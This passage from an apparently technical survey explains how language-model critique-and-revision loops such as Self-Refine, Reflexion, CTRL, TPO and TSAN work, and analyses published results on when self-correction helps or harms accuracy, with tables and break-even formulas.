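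The critique prompt includes worked examples of feedback that names a concrete phrase to change and an action to take. In one example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The critique explains that the loop makes the program slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the revision uses.

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with OpenAI models of the time. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first ones 74.6% of the time. The share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic rarely found anything to correct in the mathematics answers, with ChatGPT responding that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy on mathematics rose by more than five points.

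One set of experiments varied the critique. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% after a generic request for more efficient code, and 27.5% after specific critiques. Specific advice therefore accounts for less than half of the small total gain. It mattered more when the task was to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. Scores there were 0 without feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 43.2 with specific feedback.

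A critique can also appear useful because it supplies instructions that the first prompt left out. On one of the seven tasks, writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given words, Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt. A single response then covered 81.8% of the words, and revising it with the original feedback prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

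### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (2023) starts with an evaluation from outside the model, such as a failed test or an unfinished task. The model turns this pass-or-fail result or score into a short written reflection on what went wrong, and the program adds the reflection to the prompt for the next attempt. The model then restarts the task instead of editing its old response.

Feeding critiques back between steps suits agents, language models that take a series of actions, because an agent cannot revise an action it has already taken. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version in which an evaluator scores the record of the attempt after each action. A score of zero triggers a reflection that contains a plan. A memory holds at most three reflections and drops the oldest first.

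*Reflexion* reports a gain of 22 percentage points over strong baselines in twelve rounds on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It also reports gains of 20% on HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

How much the reflections contribute depends on where the evaluation comes from. According to Huang, Chen and colleagues, the question-answering experiments used the reference answers to decide when to stop. When they repeated the HotPotQA experiment on the same 100 questions, GPT-4 improved from 49% to 59% with the reference answers. Without them, it stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two.

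### Three conditions for a useful critique

A critique corrects a wrong response as intended only if the critic finds a real error and gives correct advice about it, and the base model follows that advice. If the critic finds the error in 60% of wrong responses, gives correct advice for 70% of those, and the base model follows 80% of the correct advice, critiques repair about 34% of wrong responses this way.

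Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6%. In a third of 35 successful cases, however, the critique was partly incorrect. A repaired response does not prove that the critique was sound, because the model can ignore the bad part of the advice or get the solution right by trying again.

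### Finding errors without outside information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its answer without tests, reference answers or other new information. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer, then answer again with the review in the prompt. For comparison, they ran a version that checked each answer against the reference and stopped as soon as it was right. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

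| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The reference answers keep the loop from changing a right answer and let it retry a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, those retries would raise accuracy even if the model guessed. The last column therefore shows the value of knowing which answers are wrong, but is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews.

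Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. One round with a different prompt lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K only to 58.0%, but none of the prompts they tried raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

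Later results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. The BoolQ result is evidence about finding errors in particular, because identifying a wrong yes-or-no answer also reveals the right one.

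Zhang also compared five ways of asking eleven models to revise their answers on BoolQ, keeping each model's first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers led the models to correct more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones grew faster.

Asking the model several times whether its answer is right does not solve the problem either. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) drew nine verdicts in each round and tested three rules for flagging an answer for revision, which required any, most or all of the verdicts to be "wrong". Rules that required fewer "wrong" verdicts caught more errors but also flagged more correct answers. Under all three rules, revision made more correct answers wrong than it fixed incorrect ones.

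A model may fail to correct an answer even when told it is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this on four-option multiple-choice questions by telling each of five models whether its first answer was right. This raised accuracy above ordinary self-reflection for all five, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that a model then corrected, varied widely between models. A model that discards its wrong first choice and guesses among the other three would be right a third of the time, so a recovery rate near 33% is not evidence of better reasoning.

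In open-ended tasks, the critic also has to notice what a response leaves out. *RefineBench* (2025) covers 1,000 problems in eleven fields and grades each response against a checklist. Most models improved little when they revised on their own over five turns, but improved substantially when they were told what was missing. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, kept improving the aspects they had already covered and failed to identify the ones they had missed.

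Outside information can reveal some mistakes that a model would otherwise have to detect itself. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a language model translates a puzzle into a logic program, and a solver runs it. Some mistakes appear as compilation errors or as a program with no solution. Revision raised the average score from 54.6% to 78.0%.

### Training a critic to help the revision

A developer can leave the base model unchanged and train a separate critic instead of asking an ordinary language model for advice. Deciding which critiques to reward is difficult. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a critique if the revision that follows it passes a set of software tests. Their method, CTRL, trains the critic in two stages.

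In the first stage of training, a model writes critiques with access to the test results, including error messages. The critic then learns to produce the same critiques without seeing those results. In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the base model writes a revision for each. Training then raises the probability of critiques whose revisions did better than the group's average. After training, the critic works without running any tests.

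Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, as both the base model and the starting point for the critic. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Source of feedback | Solved after revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
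| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Self-critique with test output | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after both stages, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

The fully trained critic works without test output but matches a self-critique that uses it. On a measure of how well a critic tells passing from failing programs, the untrained model scores 61.19 out of 100, and the critics from the two training stages score 68.55 and 69.10. The first stage therefore taught the critic most of what it learned about recognising errors, but revisions based on its feedback at that stage broke so many correct programs that the pass rate was no better than with self-critique. The second stage mainly improved the critic's advice. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger programmer than the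 critic's base model, with relative gains of up to 23.5%.

Most requests have no test suite, so for *HelpSteer3* (2025) Nvidia collected critiques and edits written by people for a wide range of open-ended requests. It used them to train a feedback model and an edit model, which criticise and revise a response written by a third model. In March 2025, this system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, using 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 90.4 and DeepSeek R1 scored 92.3. The best result came from increasing the numbers of first drafts, critiques and edits together, so it does not show how much the critiques alone contributed.

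A third approach is to train the base model to write better critiques of its own work. The training changes the model's weights, so it is not inference-time alignment, but the resulting model can run a critique loop when it answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. One version of their method trains the smaller model both to solve the task and to predict the critique of its response. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, this raised the accuracy of the model's first answers from 5.8% to 88.0%, compared with 37.3% after training on rewards alone.

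They then let the trained model criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. Learning to predict critiques made the revisions more effective, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Rewarding self-critiques when the next answer was right made little difference on mathematics. CTRL had succeeded with a similar reward, but it used a larger critic, worked on programming, and applied the reward only after a first stage based on test results. The reward alone may be too weak a signal for a model that cannot yet write a useful critique.

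### When good advice doesn't lead to a correction

Testing the last condition, whether the base model acts on good advice, requires critiques known to be good. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where available, a full worked solution. The base model first answered by itself. If it was wrong, the critic explained the error, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The base model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. Correct answers were left unchanged, so accuracy could not fall.

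Jiang and colleagues tested two Llama 4 models, Llama 3.3 70B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off. They compared this accuracy with a target, that of an ideal model that incorporates all the feedback it receives. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gap is about five to seven problems.

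The models did worst on an artificial task, multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal (base-16) arithmetic. None exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds, although the Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication with the same kind of help. The critic also struggled with hexadecimal arithmetic, but the models stayed below even a target that allowed for the critic's difficulty.

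In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues sorted the errors that remained after ten attempts and attributed most of them to the base model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Self-Refine's analysis blamed the revision step for only 6% of failures, but its critics had no access to the answers, so most failures happened before the base model had good advice to act on. *Feedback Friction* largely removes those earlier failures. The two results are compatible if poor critiques are the usual obstacle and failure to use feedback becomes the main one once the critiques are good.

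It remains unclear why models resist corrective feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options after reading that those options were wrong. Sampling more randomly and explicitly ruling out earlier answers helped, but did not fully solve the problem. The researchers could not explain the resistance by the models' confidence, the complexity of the reasoning or how familiar the subject was from training. Different models also got stuck on different questions, which suggests that the resistance does not come from the questions alone.

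Models can use written feedback to improve their responses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) inserted faults into responses and had models improve them with and without a user's feedback. A large model resolved the issue in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without, while a small model did so in 77.9% and 42.7%. The small model benefited more, evidently because it found far fewer of the faults by itself.

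### When revision breaks even

So far the examples have mostly concerned wrong responses, but a loop that cannot tell right from wrong revises both. Let a be the share of responses that are right before revision, b the break rate, the share of right responses that revision spoils, and f the fix rate, the share of wrong responses that it repairs. After revision, the right responses are those that survived plus those that it repaired:

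a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose revision breaks 5% of correct responses (b) and fixes 15% of incorrect ones (f). If 800 of 1,000 responses are initially correct, revision breaks 40 and fixes 30, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. With the same critic and base model but an initial accuracy of 40%, revision breaks 20 correct responses and fixes 90 incorrect ones, so accuracy rises to 47%.

Subtracting a from a′ gives a change of (1 − a)f − ab. Revision therefore helps if

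f / b > a / (1 − a), or equivalently a < f / (f + b).

With the rates above, the break-even accuracy is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition. For revision to help, the fix rate has to exceed three times the break rate at 75% accuracy, and nineteen times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, revision that breaks more than one in nineteen right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

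The rates in the next table come from the counts that Zhang and Xie and colleagues report. The fourth column gives the fix rate at which revision would have broken even.

| Revision | Accuracy before | Break rate | Fix rate needed | Actual fix rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
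| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with self-critique, CodeContests | 7.9% | 23% | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with CTRL critic, CodeContests | 7.9% | 11% | 0.9% | 5.1% | +3.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B repaired a larger share of its errors than Olmo-3.1-32B, but its accuracy fell because it also changed more of its many correct answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Coder's self-critiques led it to break almost a quarter of its correct programs and repair one in forty of its wrong ones. Its pass rate still rose because few of its programs were correct to begin with. On easier problems, where more programs start out correct, the same rates would sharply lower the pass rate.

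The condition also helps interpret the GPT-4 result on GSM8K, where the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong initially, so, as Reitich points out, revision must have broken between eight and seventeen correct answers. The published totals are consistent with GPT-4 repairing any number of its nine errors, from none to all. In the version with reference answers, where revision could not break correct answers, the rise from 191 to 195 means that GPT-4 repaired exactly four.

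A positive fix rate does not show that the critique helped. Xie and colleagues treat independent sampling as a special case of the same model, in which a new draft has the same chance of being right whether the previous one was right or wrong. A language model that ignored every critique and started again would therefore still fix some responses and break others.

### Whether the rates stay constant

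If b and f stay the same from round to round, the formula also predicts the effect of repeated revision. After t rounds, accuracy is

aₜ = a* + (1 − b − f)ᵗ · (a₀ − a*), where a* = f / (f + b).

The limit a* is the break-even point described earlier. With b = 5% and f = 15%, accuracy that starts at 40% rises over three rounds to 47%, 52.6% and 57.1%, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls to 79%, 78.2% and 77.6%. Both approach 75%, where each round breaks as many answers as it fixes.

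Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next rounds. The predictions closely matched actual accuracy over five rounds. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value. In each new round, they asked the question again with the previous answer in the prompt. The loop had no written critique and no memory of earlier rounds, which makes constant rates more plausible than in a loop like Self-Refine.

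The fix rate should also fall from round to round, because easy errors are fixed first. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 30% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The fix rate in the first round is 15%. Only 41% of the remaining errors are repairable, so the fix rate in the second round is about 12%.

*Feedback Friction* is a sharper test because its loop never revised a right answer, so b = 0. If the fix rate were also constant, accuracy would approach 100%. Yang and colleagues observed this in their own experiment with a perfect verifier, but the models in *Feedback Friction* levelled off below even the lower target. Some problems evidently had a fix rate close to zero. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) finds large differences between models. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model had corrected 68% and 61% of their errors after three rounds, while a DeepSeek model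 stopped at 20% after the first round. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which a model can catch on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

The cause of a plateau therefore can't be identified from the plateau alone. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that repaired a mistake in one round and introduced a new one two rounds later, ending near their initial accuracy. The constant-rate formula predicts this balance of fixes and breaks. A loop that has run out of errors it can repair would produce a similar curve, but a verifier that better protects right answers would not raise its accuracy.

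Rates measured on one set of tasks may also not predict accuracy on another. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solution, estimated the two rates on some of the problems, and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when both parts had the same mixture of simple and complex problems. It rose to 7.1 points when the second part had only one level of complexity, and estimating separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

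The rates depend just as much on which model gives the help. When Llama 3.2 read solutions by Mistral, it fixed 32 of its own answers and broke 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 answers and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These results come from worked solutions rather than critiques, but break and fix rates for critiques are also specific to a particular critic, base model and set of tasks.

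Even the measured rates can be misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a benchmark program may fail to extract a correct answer that is in the wrong format. If the revision fixes the format, the benchmark counts a repair even though the reasoning has not improved. This may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K in Zhang's test. Song and colleagues measured the same model at 37.6% on MATH500, a set of much harder competition problems, so its low initial score on GSM8K probably had a cause other than weak mathematical ability.

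## Combining reward scores with written critiques

Researchers combine reward scores with written critiques because a reward model can rank two drafts but can't explain the ranking, and a language model can explain why one draft is better but often can't reliably tell which one is. Some have a reward model rank the drafts and the base model write a critique that interprets the ranking. Others train a single model to write a critique and derive a score from it.

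### Test-Time Preference Optimization

In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO), Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the base model work out what a reward model scores highly and revise its responses accordingly. TPO handles a request x as follows.

1. The base model writes N responses. The reward model scores them, and the program stores responses and scores in a cache.
2. The program takes the highest-scoring response in the cache, v, and the lowest-scoring one, v̂.
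3. The base model reads the request and both responses, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". It describes their strengths and weaknesses and explains why one won. Li and colleagues call this text the "textual loss".
4. The base model turns the explanation into instructions for improving v, the "textual gradient".
5. It writes N new responses that follow the instructions. The reward model scores them, and the program adds them to the cache.
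6. After D rounds of steps 2 to 5, the program returns the highest-scoring response in the cache.

With the usual settings of N = 5 and D = 2, the base model writes fifteen responses, two explanations and two sets of instructions.

Like Iterative Agent Decoding, TPO puts the ranking in the prompt but not the scores. Unlike Iterative Agent Decoding, it has the base model explain the ranking before revising. It also uses the lowest-scoring response in the whole cache as the rejected response, rather than the loser of the latest comparison. If revisions score higher than first drafts, the same poor first draft can be the rejected response in every round.

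One printed example uses the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen response describes five methods, from digging wells to catching fog in nets. The rejected response is a single sentence that suggests digging a hole or collecting morning dew. According to the explanation, the first response is good for its range and detail, while the second is oversimplified. The instructions that follow are to include real examples, the limits of each method, practical tips and references. The revision adds examples, such as fog nets in the Atacama Desert, and advice on saving water, but no references. It also leaves out morning dew, an idea that only the rejected response contained.

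The reward model supplied only scores, so "range and detail" is the base model's guess at why the chosen response scored higher. The response's length or numbered list may have mattered more. The base model is prompted to explain why the chosen response won, not to judge whether it should have, so it will probably give reasons even for a wrong ranking.

The instructions can also address problems that the comparison doesn't reveal. In the customer example, the first two queries both wrongly include Ana, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. The base model gets another chance to notice it in step 4, when it considers how to improve the better query.

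### The analogy with gradient descent

TPO takes its vocabulary and two of its three prompts from TextGrad, a framework for improving systems made up of several language-model calls. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) modelled TextGrad on backpropagation, which works backwards through a neural network to calculate how each weight affects the error. After a prompt produces an answer and a judge evaluates it, TextGrad has a language model use the evaluation to suggest improvements to the answer. The model then uses those suggestions to propose improvements to the prompt, and finally rewrites the prompt.

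TextGrad can also be used as a critique loop to revise a single answer. Used this way, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 51% to 55%. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% unaided, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad, whose critiques included the results of some local tests.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients a metaphor for textual feedback. In TPO, the terms correspond as follows.

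| Gradient descent | TPO |
|---|---|
| Weights to adjust | Response to revise |
| Loss, a number | Explanation of why one response beat another |
| Gradient, the slope of the loss for each weight | Instructions for improvement |
| Step size | No equivalent |
| Subtracting the gradient times the step size | Writing a new response |

The analogy fails because a numerical gradient is calculated from the loss itself. If the loss is (v − 3)² and v is 5, the slope is 4. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope moves v to 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56, and any sufficiently small step against the slope would also lower it. In TPO, the base model infers the instructions from how the reward model ranked two responses, and following them may lower the score. If that happens, the program can't take a smaller step in the same direction, because a rewrite can change any part of the response. SEA, by contrast,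 calculates a numerical gradient of the reward model's score.

TPO makes up for this by sampling N revisions from each set of instructions and keeping the best response found so far. As in Iterative Agent Decoding, this selection keeps the best score from falling, even when the instructions are poor. Li and colleagues call the repeated rounds "test-time training", but the weights stay fixed and nothing carries over from one request to the next.

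TextGrad has no built-in check on whether its feedback is valid. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds one that splits the reasoning into steps, generates variants of them and takes a majority vote. Using it to check TextGrad's evaluations raised performance from 68.2% to 70.4% and took an average of 5.9 language-model calls.

### What TPO gained

Li and colleagues tested TPO on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not on preferences, and on two models already trained on preferences. They used two reward models, FsfairX and one from the Tulu 3 project. For comparison, they trained a version of the SFT model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to favour the better response in each training pair. They used FsfairX to choose those pairs, so that the DPO model and TPO could learn from the same reward model.

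The table shows results with N = 5 and D = 2. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 |
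| with TPO, FsfairX | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| with TPO, Tulu 3 reward model | 70.5 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 |
| with TPO, FsfairX | 69.5 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | 53.8 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| with TPO, FsfairX | 72.2 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 62.2 |

TPO improved every result in the table, but longer responses probably explain part of the gain on open-ended requests. With FsfairX, the SFT model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 23.7 points, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 5.2. The instructions in the desert example also mostly asked for additions. Li and colleagues report raw win rates for Arena-Hard, so some of the 26-point gain may also come from length. The gain of about nine points on MATH-500 doesn't have this problem, because answers are scored on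 correctness.

Part of every gain comes from choosing among fifteen responses, a benefit that best-of-15 sampling would also provide. The benchmark results don't include a best-of-15 baseline, though Li and colleagues do compare TPO with larger best-of-N samples by win rate.

FsfairX scored the responses on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts. When FsfairX also guided the TPO loop, the SFT model's average score on HH-RLHF rose from −4.1 to −0.6. This alone shows only that the loop raised the score it was selecting for. When the Tulu 3 reward model guided the loop instead, the FsfairX score rose further, to 0.1. TPO therefore did more than exploit peculiarities of one reward model, although both belong to the Llama 3 family and may share some errors.

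To test whether the rejected response helps, Li and colleagues compared TPO with a version that gave the base model only the best response in the cache and asked for its strengths and weaknesses. The SFT model's reward scores improved with both, but more with TPO from the second round on. Models that had already undergone preference training gained little from revision without the rejected response. Comparing the two responses evidently helps the base model raise the reward score, but Li and colleagues measured this control only by that score, so the result doesn't show that quality improved.

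TPO failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HH-RLHF, the average reward score of the sampled responses fell from round to round, as the critiques led the model to write worse drafts. The response that TPO returned still could not have scored below the best first draft, because that draft stayed in the cache. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to weak instruction-following, which is plausible because the model has to explain a ranking, turn the explanation into advice and then apply it.

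The TPO paper also compares the computation used by TPO with that used in training. Training the DPO model took about 72,840 petaFLOPs (one petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations), while TPO takes about 9.3 per request, or roughly 0.013% as much. After about 7,800 requests, TPO has used more computation in total than the training did. TPO is therefore better suited to preferences that change often or apply to few requests than to a fixed preference in a heavily used service.

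### Width and depth

TPO can use more computation by increasing its width, the number of responses per round (N), or its depth, the number of rounds (D). With no rounds, it is ordinary best-of-N. The base model writes N(D + 1) responses and makes 2D additional calls for explanations and instructions. It can write the responses within a round in parallel, but each round adds three steps that must run in sequence.

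On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that three combinations reached similar reward scores. The table adds what each one requires.

| Setting | Responses | Calls to the base model | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 15, D = 2 | 45 | 49 | 7 |
| N = 10, D = 3 | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| N = 5, D = 4 | 25 | 33 | 13 |

The deepest search needed the fewest responses, presumably because each round starts from better advice, but it would be the slowest if many calls could run in parallel.

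Both kinds of expansion have diminishing returns. Reward scores rose and then levelled off as N increased from 5 to 20, and the first round of revision brought the largest improvement. With N = 20 and D = 5, the SFT model wrote 120 responses per request, eight times the usual number. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 69.7 to 77.5, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 71.2% to 71.8%.

### Combining several good responses

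TPO compares the best response with the worst, so it can overlook useful parts of the others. In *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN), Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to combine several good responses. TSAN samples a set of responses, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best k. A language model compares these k responses in writing, then uses the comparison to write a new response that combines their strengths. A critique of the new response leads to M revisions. The reward model scores the new responses, and the k best found so far enter the next round. The critique can also propose changes to the prompts used for comparing and combining.

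TSAN's name refers to self-attention, which language models use internally to weigh different parts of a text with numbers. The name is a metaphor too, because TSAN uses a written comparison instead of numerical weights.

Combining responses seems most useful when their strengths are independent, as when two lists cover different methods of finding water. But parts of two SQL queries may work only in their original queries, so joining them could produce a query that fails.

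Mo and colleagues compared TSAN with TPO on two models, using k = 4, M = 4 and five rounds. They compressed the weights of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT to four bits each.

| Benchmark | 70B-SFT alone | with TPO | with TSAN | gpt-oss 20B alone | with TPO | with TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
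| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3.0 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

TSAN did better than TPO on every benchmark with gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the results with the SFT model were mixed. The SFT model's accuracy on MATH-500 before any revision was also puzzlingly low, at 22.0% compared with 61.8% in the TPO experiments. Compression may not be the only reason, since Mistral-Small also scored 27.6% instead of 57.6%, and Mo and colleagues don't list it as compressed. The two sets of experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

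Length again affects the results. With Qwen-3-Plus, a model available only through a commercial interface, TSAN raised the Arena-Hard 2 score from 47.3 to 72.1 and the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got worse with TPO, improved over the first rounds of TSAN. Mo and colleagues suggest that small models find it easier to compare concrete responses than to interpret abstract criticism. If so, the form of the feedback may have contributed as much to the TPO failure as the model's size. The evidence is again a reward score on HH-RLHF, and Mo and colleagues rely on the published result for TPO. They estimate that TSAN takes 11.78 petaFLOPs per request, about 27% more than TPO.

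### Training one model to criticise and score

In TPO and TSAN, the critique comes after the score and can't affect it. A generative reward model writes the critique first, and a program then extracts the score from the text.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained such a model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, starting from Google's Gemma-2-27B. Given a request and one or more responses, it writes principles (criteria suited to the request), then a critique based on them, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The model was first trained on sampled critiques whose scores agreed with the known preference. Reinforcement learning then rewarded critiques for leading to the right score, with a reward of 1 if the better response received the highest score and −1 if not.

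Good criteria seem to help a model judge responses more accurately. In a preliminary test on difficult comparisons between chat responses, the original Gemma model chose correctly 59.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself and to 68.0% with criteria that had already led GPT-4o to the right scores.

A generative reward model can also use extra computation to improve its scores. An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles and critiques each time, so a program can add up the scores from several critiques. Average accuracy on four sets of comparisons rose from 69.9% with one critique to 71.0% with 32. Liu and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether a critique had led to correct scores. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when they counted only the half of the critiques that this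 model rated highest.

Adding a critique to an ordinary reward model did not have the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested a reward model that writes a critique and then outputs a score as a number, not as part of the text. Its critiques varied a lot between samples but its scores hardly changed, so the scores evidently depended little on the critiques. Using eight samples improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

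These experiments measured how well the models choose between existing responses. They don't show whether a base model could use the critiques to write better responses.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the score

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and training that checks only the choice will reward whatever critique came before it. The same problem arises with mathematical proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. If experts gave the proof a score of s and the verifier gives it s′, the reward for the score is

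R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that correctly gives a proof 0.5 receives the full reward even if it invented the fault it cites. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of a sample of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied R_score by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis with invented faults receives little or no reward even if its score is right.

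The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Equally accurate scores can therefore accompany critiques of very different quality. The size of the gain is less certain, because the meta-verifier measured the same quality that it had rewarded during training.

Open-ended requests have no proof to check, but people can point out what a good critique should cover. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from 12,000 human critiques. One model learns to turn a request and two responses into a list of key points, and another checks whether a generated critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the quality of the critique is

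q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. A critique receives a reward of 1 + λq if it leads to the right choice and 0 if it leads to the wrong one, where λ sets how much quality counts. After training, the reward model works without the two checking models.

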